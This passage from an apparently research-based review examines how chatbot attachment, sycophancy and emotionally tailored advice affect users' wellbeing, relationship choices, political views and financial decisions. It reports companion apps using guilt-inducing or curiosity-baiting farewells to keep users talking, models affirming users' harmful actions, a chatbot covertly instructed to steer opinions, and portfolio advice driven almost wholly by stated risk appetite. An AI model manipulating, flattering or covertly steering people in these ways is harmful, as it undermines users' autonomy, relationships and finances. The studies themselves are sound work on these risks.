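Kirk and colleagues also separated liking from wanting, a distinction from research on addiction. In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew, mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which is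 a possible early sign of dependence but not a diagnosis. The researchers estimate that one additional person develops this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The moderately relationship-seeking version, at 0.5, produced the most attachment, while the strongest version put people off. A chatbot can therefore foster attachment without declaring its love. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to about 0.3 on the same scale, which is already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

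### When reliance becomes overreliance

Averages like these can't identify which users are in trouble. Nguyen and colleagues tried to identify them from their conversations, using a two-part taxonomy. The first part lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the chatbot, claiming that only it can meet one's needs, or becoming distressed when it steps out of its role. The second lists 35 harms, including sadness, loss of autonomy and damaged relationships with other people. The researchers counted a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot, so if Ruth was already miserable because of her manager, her misery would not count.

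Two of the behaviours directly relate to advice. *Parasocial trust* means treating the chatbot's personal advice as credible, and *emotional deference* means giving the chatbot authority over an emotional judgement, such as whether one is overreacting to a partner.

Three to five annotators read each of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed a behaviour. Parasocial trust appeared in 22 conversations and emotional deference in 13.

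The 63.2% figure doesn't show that most of these users were overreliant, since the most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and one example was a user asking a character about its "life as a spy". Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%), mostly as negative emotions. The taxonomy lists "emotional dependence" as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, so some of the link between behaviours and harms comes from the definitions. People who donate their chats may differ from those who don't, and the data omit harms that users never mentioned to the chatbot.

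Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same behaviours. They gave three open models one message at a time, with up to five messages before and after it, and asked about each behaviour separately. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

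For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70 (a perfect detector scores 1). The best F1 score was 0.93 for emotional deference and 0.91 for parasocial trust. The models missed every case of compulsive return and of users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people, but the conversations contained only six such cases in total.

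These scores would be lower in a real product, where emotional deference is rarer. It appeared in one in five test messages, but in only 87 of the 12,726 user messages across all the conversations. A detector with precision and recall of 0.93 in the test would have wrongly flagged about 1.75% of the other messages. At the same rates across all the conversations, it would find 81 real cases and raise about 221 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The true false-alarm rate might be lower, because the researchers deliberately made half of the negative examples difficult. Still, a company would be wise to look for repeated flags before intervening.

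### Loneliness and well-being

A close relationship with a chatbot might be worth some dependence if it made people happier. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research which found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Longer trials have found smaller benefits or none.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

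On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible explanations.

The differences between the assigned groups were small. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Adjusting for time spent is a weakness because the assignment affected it, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent equal time can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

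The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, sets out the two research questions registered in advance, which were about voice and topic rather than heavy use. "Heavy" is also relative, since participants averaged about five minutes a day and the highest individual average was 28.

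Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots briefly lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points but had no measurable effect on their health after a month. The effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any average benefit or harm was probably very small. The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

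People who discussed their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have harmed them, though. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had only one conversation with the chatbot, the policy group had improved over the month, while the emotional group was about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that would have been better spent on something else. But they didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than those within each trial.

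Surveys of existing companion users have found less encouraging results. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI and analysed chats donated by 237 of them. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship. Using it for companionship was associated with lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25), and the association was stronger among people who used it intensively or disclosed a lot to it.

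Disclosure usually goes with better well-being in human relationships (Stanford University, 2026). The researchers suspect that a chatbot can't truly reciprocate and may respond badly to emotional confidences. But people in distress also have more to confide. The most intimate messages in the donated chats were about trauma, bereavement and suicidal thoughts, which a chatbot probably didn't cause in most cases. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations.

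*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn have made them lonelier. If both are true, comparing users with non-users at a single moment will exaggerate the harm, so it helps to follow people for longer. An earlier survey of companion users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness.

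### Delaying the goodbye

Some companion apps also encourage people to stay after they have decided to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The replies used emotional pressure 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used it. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five.

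In an experiment, 1,161 US adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They received a randomly chosen reply and were free to leave or keep talking.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Says a friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Objects that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
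| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a stage direction | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained why the hint worked so well. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, as people wrote back to object. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, about 75% of people repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot as they left.

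Guilt may matter more in a long relationship than after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one user who regarded her companion as a romantic partner told it she felt guilty for not making more time for it. The 15-minute experiment doesn't show that manipulative farewells create a lasting habit. They may do the opposite, since in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

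The audit can't establish why the apps behave this way. A company that earns money from advertisements or subscriptions benefits from longer sessions and may have instructed its chatbot to prolong them. The model could also have learned clingy behaviour from romantic fiction, or from training on users' reactions. Flourish's result suggests that companies can avoid this behaviour, whatever its cause.

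### When a companion changes or disappears

Users sometimes discover how attached they are to a chatbot only when the company changes it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users protested under the slogan #keep4o and called the new model cold or soulless. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access that February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

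*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents how users described losing GPT-4o. One wrote of being "in full grief mode" and wished for a chance to say goodbye, and another called the change traumatic because it meant losing a "digital friend". A third had named the chatbot Rui and felt that Rui no longer existed without GPT-4o, even though the app and its name were the same. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. Others in the same collection of comments complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly or contradicted itself, so the protest wasn't entirely about attachment.

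Users reacted similarly when Replika removed erotic roleplay and when the companion app Soulmate shut down. Some Soulmate users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping after the shutdown. The people who post about such losses are probably among the most attached, so their posts don't show how common this grief is.

Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some idea of how ordinary users react. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although this was optional and took extra time. Many may just have been polite, but those who said goodbye reported much more sadness about the conversations ending, 66 points compared with 36 among those who didn't.

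Users' grief over a lost or altered chatbot shows that a company can take away someone's main source of comfort, or change its personality, with a software update. A user who also relied on the old model for advice loses a familiar adviser at the same time, probably while upset. The grief doesn't prove that the relationship was harmful, since people also grieve for good friends.

### From emotional trust to trust in advice

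Ruth usually feels better after talking to the chatbot, so she has good evidence that it can comfort her, but none that it understands employment or household finances. Researchers call the sense that a partner is caring *affective trust*, and the belief that it can do a task accurately *cognitive trust*. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) suggests that one can spread to the other through the *halo effect*, in which people who notice one good quality assume there are others. The paper's argument is conceptual, so evidence for it has to come from experiments.

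In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched a field with a robotic dog for cubes that would help them crack a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog, which found useful cubes for some students and kept making mistakes for others. It also ignored some students and followed others attentively, dancing when they succeeded and hanging its head when they failed. Students trusted the attentive but incompetent dog about as much as a competent one. They trusted the dog much less when it was both incompetent and inattentive.

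An earlier experiment by members of the same team is closer to Ruth's situation, because participants didn't know what the robot could do. A robot resembling a desk lamp leaned towards people and looked at them while they talked about their plans for the future. They judged it more capable than people who talked to it when it was inattentive, and some said its attention implied that it could handle complex tasks. Both experiments involved brief meetings with robots and measured what people said about their trust, not whether they followed advice.

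The evidence on chatbots is about warmth rather than an established bond. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot gave each person three correct answers and three wrong ones. People could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded whether they did. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing trust in chatbots, and some always checked while others never did. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and another in which warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

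Kirk and colleagues' results complicate the halo explanation. If friendliness made a chatbot seem more competent, participants should have found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. They didn't, but they still relied on them slightly more. They may have gone back because they enjoyed talking to the chatbot, and then used the advice it gave them. The reliance score can't show whether this happened, because it combines wanting to discuss problems with the AI and using what it said.

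Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more emotionally dependent on it. They measured trust only at the end of the four-week study, so trust could have led to dependence or the reverse. Individual conversations are just as ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues describe a user who told her chatbot companion that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and things went badly. She clearly gave its opinion a lot of weight, but they had discussed her relationship at length, and she may have trusted it because she thought its earlier advice was good rather than because she was attached to it.

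A direct test would randomly assign people to a friendly or a formal chatbot for several weeks, then have both give the same advice, some of it wrong, on an unfamiliar subject such as pensions. If people with the friendly chatbot followed more of the bad advice, their emotional trust would have carried over to its judgement. None of these experiments let a bond form over weeks and then tested reliance in this way.

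## Whether people follow the advice, and with what effect

Ruth could trust the chatbot completely and still not resign. People often accept advice without acting on it, so researchers have to find out what people did afterwards, and they have mostly done this by asking them.

An *intention* is what people say they will do, usually when asked minutes after the conversation. A *report* is what they later say they did. An *action* is something another person could check, such as the resignation letter Ruth sent her manager. Intentions fade, and reports can be wrong because people misremember or give the answer they think a researcher wants. Even a confirmed action doesn't show that the advice caused it. If Ruth had decided to resign before she opened the app, she could truthfully say that she followed the chatbot's advice, even though it didn't change her decision.

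### The UK advice trial

The best evidence on whether people say they act on AI advice comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions to identify a specific problem, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed its advice.

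The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Eight of these combined three choices: whether GPT-4o had detailed or minimal safety instructions, whether it had to give specific, practical advice, and whether it had access to the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The control group, the ninth condition, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest instead.

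| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Personal advice, all eight conditions | 75.6% |
| Personal advice, with access to personal information | 77.7% |
| Personal advice, without it | 73.6% |
| Personal advice on problems that participants rated most severe | 62% |
| Hobby chat (control) | 59.5% |

The 75.6% is much less striking when compared with the control group, where most people also said they had followed the suggestions GPT-4o made in chats about hobbies. Someone who tried a new board game and someone who started going to bed earlier would both count as having followed advice. Much of the figure may therefore reflect people's general willingness to try easy suggestions, or to tell a researcher they did.

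Discussing a personal problem raised the figure by 16 percentage points. This increase isn't the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed, because the two groups received different advice, the personal conversations contained more of it, and some people would have gone to bed earlier anyway. To measure the chatbot's influence, the researchers would have needed a group with the same problems and no chatbot.

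Giving the assistant personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice by about 4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 8. The information came from questionnaires. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that an assistant with a memory of many conversations might have a larger effect, but the trial can't confirm this. The safety instructions and the request for practical advice made no reliable difference to whether people followed the advice.

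People were only slightly more cautious about serious matters. They were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, and the rate fell to 62% for the most severe problems. The researchers also had a language model rate the stakes of the advice, meaning how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. The rate at which people followed advice didn't vary reliably with the stakes and stayed above 60% for the highest-stakes advice. But most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems, so "high" is relative to this group, and the result is little evidence of whether people would resign on a chatbot's advice as readily as they would start a diet.

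Overall sycophancy in the conversations did not predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers afterwards analysed the parts of sycophancy separately, they found that flattery did predict it. But they didn't assign people to receive more or less flattery, so flattery may not be why they followed the advice. People who seek compliments may also be more inclined to do as the chatbot suggests.

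### Well-being after the advice

Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires on mood, health, sleep and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about a hobby, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Thinking about a problem for 20 minutes might lower the score with any listener. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

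Participants whose chatbot had their personal information were doing slightly better at follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows through on things. The rates at which participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or became clearly worse, were roughly 6% to 8% in every condition.

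The trial found that discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o was no better for people than discussing a hobby with it, and no worse after a few weeks. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation helped.

The conditions were also unusually safe. The researchers told participants to treat the advice with caution. A second model checked each reply, and GPT-4o replaced any that it flagged as harmful. The researchers judged that 0.09% of replies had been potentially harmful, and that 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. These figures are imprecise because the experts whose ratings trained the filter often disagreed with each other, particularly about mental health.

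Each participant had only one session, with no chance for a bond to form, and the sample came from the general population rather than people in crisis. Participants themselves reported whether and how they followed the advice, so someone who said they "talked to their manager" may have had the difficult conversation the chatbot suggested or just mentioned the problem in passing.

### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

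The UK trial didn't vary whether GPT-4o agreed with people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied whether AI agreed with people about quarrels. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, approve of what users have done or plan to do. They calculated the share of replies that affirmed the user's action among those that clearly took a side.

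Overall, the models reportedly affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On ordinary requests for advice, the excess was 48%, against a human rate of 39%. The researchers also selected Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, which made the human rate zero by design, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These three figures average about 49, so the overall result is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

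Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

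| Experiment | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the sycophantic version with the critical one. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where willingness to repair fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People may be harder to sway about a quarrel they have lived through than about one they have only read about.

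Participants nonetheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the live chat and the first imagined-quarrel experiment, they trusted its ability and integrity 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair", and agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

How right people felt and how willing they were to apologise depended on whether the reply took their side. Warm wording made no significant difference to either, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a kind tone alone would have persuaded Ruth to resign. Warmth could still do harm indirectly, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can make it agree more. Participants in the experiment trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it affected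 their judgement just as much.

Most of these outcomes measure intentions. An exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person comes a little closer to measuring behaviour. In the non-sycophantic condition, 75% of letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. However, participants who had only imagined a quarrel had no real recipient for their letter.

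### Who should be the comparison?

The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Both effects are plausible, but only the first would mean that the chatbot left people worse off than if they had never asked.

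Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026). Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not represent ordinary social life well, because people flatter each other there too. Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic.

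In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel because users often expect neutrality from AI. The results also held with paid online workers' judgements. They left open whether a close friend would agree more or less than a stranger. A friend is the relevant comparison for Ruth, because she would probably have asked one otherwise.

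In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten short decisions, drawn from a set of 30 that included dividing money with a stranger and choosing investments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making their final choice, while a comparison group decided alone.

The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The gap between the two sides was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the chatbot than without it. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that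 the chatbot would drive people apart.

This is probably because a biased adviser can still supply useful information. The chatbot mentioned facts and some counterarguments, and people may have discounted its flattery. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks with a correct answer. Similarly, Ruth's chatbot could have taken her side and still helped by asking how long her last job search took. It didn't ask, and a reply that omits every opposing consideration leaves the user without the information needed to correct for its bias.

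Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophancy. These results are compatible, because people may prefer an agreeable chatbot to one that criticises them, yet dislike one that flatters them more than they are used to. The experiment is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't always make decisions more extreme. But the decisions were brief and impersonal, so it is weaker evidence about someone who is angry after being humiliated by a manager and is about to resign.

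### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The largest longer-term test concerns political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to every person) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other versions had no such instructions.

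At the end of the study, some people who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. This moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert persuasion. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about 1.

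The covert message often failed to reach people. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service, 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Only about 3.4% of all conversations in the assigned group mentioned it.

Limited reach wasn't the whole explanation, however. The covert instructions raised the share of people who received a persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people whom the message reached:

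0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This assumes that the instructions had no effect on anyone who never saw the message. The result is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, and the covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it, but they didn't use it measurably less during the eight weeks.

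### From political opinions to personal decisions

In the covert experiment, the researchers struggled to bring their topic into the conversation. Ruth raised the topic herself by asking her chatbot whether she should leave, and it could answer at length about that decision. Her situation is therefore closer to the open conversation than to eight weeks of passing remarks, so the small effect in the covert experiment is not very reassuring about personal advice.

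The large effect of the open conversation may not carry over to Ruth's case either. People can change their opinion of basic income without risking anything, whereas Ruth has rent to pay and already knows a great deal about her own job. The political chatbot also argued against people's views, while a sycophantic adviser usually supports what the user wants to do. Ruth would resist such advice less, but it might also make less difference because she was already leaning that way, and the danger is that it could turn a passing wish into a decision.

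A short-lived effect can be enough to influence a decision made soon afterwards. Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect, 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered a natural opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey. They warn against treating this as causal, because the group depended on how people used the chatbot. If persuasion does fade within days, it would matter more for a letter sent the same day than for an election months away.

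The experiment provides little evidence about emotional bonds. Four weeks of use raised average trust in the service only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert effect was larger among people who already trusted the service (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also paid participants for having at least ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason other than loneliness to come back.

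The findings apply most directly to hidden steering, such as a company instructing its chatbot to mention a sponsor's savings account whenever money comes up. Judging by this experiment, passing mentions would probably persuade few people, though people may be easier to sway about an unfamiliar product than about a policy.

### Testing the whole chain

No published study appears to have tested the full sequence, in which a person attached to a chatbot receives emotionally adapted advice and then makes a major decision that researchers can verify. The closest studies each cover part of it.

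*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the full sequence, using relationship advice. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot used either a memory of the earlier sessions, a profile from a questionnaire, or no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers asked whether people would act on the advice, but not whether they had. In a pilot, the model had sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this. That was a sensible precaution, but it removed some of the behaviour that a test of the full sequence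 would need to examine.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer trial with better comparisons. The trial assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks. The result in the title could matter a great deal for someone deciding whether to leave a partner, but that result concerns how people felt about human company rather than what they decided.

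| Study | Contact with the chatbot | What the researchers varied | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | Topic, instructions and personal information | Reported action |
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or one chat | Agreement, and in one experiment warmth | Intention to repair a relationship |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Short chats about separate tasks | Use of a chatbot and its sycophancy | Choices in small tasks |
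| Akbulut and colleagues | Five daily conversations | Personal information | Attitudes and intentions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Up to 20 conversations over four weeks | Relationship-seeking, topic and memory | Attachment and reported reliance |
| Velez and colleagues | Twelve weeks | Covert or open persuasion | Political opinions |

In some transcripts of real conversations, users acted on distorted beliefs, but a transcript can't show what they would have done without the chatbot.

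A full trial would be difficult to run. Researchers can't ethically encourage lonely people to become attached to a chatbot and then have it give them bad advice about their jobs. They could compare ordinary versions of a product and record what people decide, but major decisions are rare. Suppose 2% of users resign in a given month anyway, and a more agreeable chatbot raises that to 3%. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also have to follow them long enough to learn whether those who resigned were glad they had.

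## Decisions about money

Advice about money is easier to study than advice about resigning because it often includes a number. If a chatbot tells someone to put 60% of their savings in shares, researchers can change one detail about that person, ask again and measure how much the percentage changes.

Many people ask AI for financial advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of British and American adults had used language models for financial guidance. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance, according to Robinson's *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* (2026). Robinson is chief technology officer of Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts and works with OpenAI.

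### Willingness and capacity

*Suitability* is the requirement that financial advice fit both a client's willingness to bear risk and their capacity to bear it. Regulators hold professional advisers to this standard. Willingness is an attitude, which only the client can state. Capacity depends on facts such as income, debts, savings and how soon the client will need the money.

Suppose Owen and Carla each inherit £6,000. Both spend £1,800 a month, and both tell a chatbot that they are excited, want to make the money grow and rate their appetite for risk at 8 out of 10. Owen has £12,000 in cash and no debts. Carla has £1,800 in cash, enough for one month, and owes £6,000 on a credit card that charges 2% a month. She pays the £120 interest every month but never reduces the balance.

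The chatbot advises both of them to put the whole inheritance into a share fund, which falls by 30% over the next year.

| After one year | Owen | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | £4,200 | £4,200 |
| Loss on the fund | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| Card interest paid | £0 | £1,440 |
| Card debt | £0 | £6,000 |
| How long cash would last without pay | More than six months | One month |

Carla is £3,240 worse off than if she had paid off the card, because she has lost £1,800 on the fund and paid £1,440 in interest. The fund would have had to gain more than 24% for her to come out ahead. If she and Owen both then lost their jobs, he could live on his cash and wait for the fund to recover, but after a month she would have to sell at the low price or borrow more. A careful adviser would probably have told her to pay off most of the card and keep the rest as emergency savings.

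Carla may be sincere about her appetite for risk. But a chatbot that mirrors her excitement gives her and Owen the same advice, because they sound alike and neither has mentioned the facts that distinguish them. It could congratulate her warmly and still ask what she owes and how long she could manage without pay. Ruth's chatbot did not ask these questions either when it calculated how long her £11,000 would last.

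### How much depends on one answer

Asking Carla about her debts would help only if her answer changed the advice. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested how much each detail about a client affects the portfolio a model recommends. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, risk tolerance and other details varied almost independently of one another. They asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from the same 20 investment products. They then trained simpler models to predict the portfolios from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

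For most of the models, stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income carried very little. Clients who described themselves as aggressive got shares, and those who described themselves as conservative got bonds. The full-size GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo summarised the pattern for each type of asset with a concentration score:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

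Each s is the fraction of the total weight that one input carries, so the score is 1 if a single input carries all of it. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, so one input carried at least 78% of the weight. When GPT-4o had to search the web first, its score fell by 65% for cash and savings but rose by 16% for shares.

These results mean that a plausible portfolio with a fluent explanation can depend almost entirely on one answer, and a client who sees only their own portfolio has no way to notice this. They don't prove that any particular portfolio was wrong, since reasonable advisers disagree about how much someone should hold in shares.

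The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41% chose a different option out of four the second time. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the details of 800 of these households and asked what percentage of its financial assets each household should hold in shares. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept every other fact the same.

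| Model | Average change in recommended shares (points) | Change when the risk answer differed (points) | Change when the same question was repeated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
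| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

When a household with $10,000 had changed its answer, the recommended amount in shares moved by roughly $2,400 to $3,500. The last column shows that randomness in the models can't explain this. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people probably had good reason to change their minds. But Bakshi and colleagues also found swings of 11 to 18 points using answers from a European study that repeated its risk question after six months, with no crisis in between.

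Younger people received the least stable advice. The average swing was 20.4 points for households under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also moved their allocations further for each change.

Some movement is reasonable, because people's attitudes to risk do change and advice should respond. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for correcting an unreliable measurement:

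estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here x is the stated answer and m is the answer predicted from the household's other facts. The correlation between people's first and second answers, ρ, was 0.47, and the other facts predicted 21% of the variation in answers (R² = 0.21). That makes λ about 0.33, so an adviser should treat a one-level change in the stated answer as a change of about a third of a level. The models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this benchmark implies.

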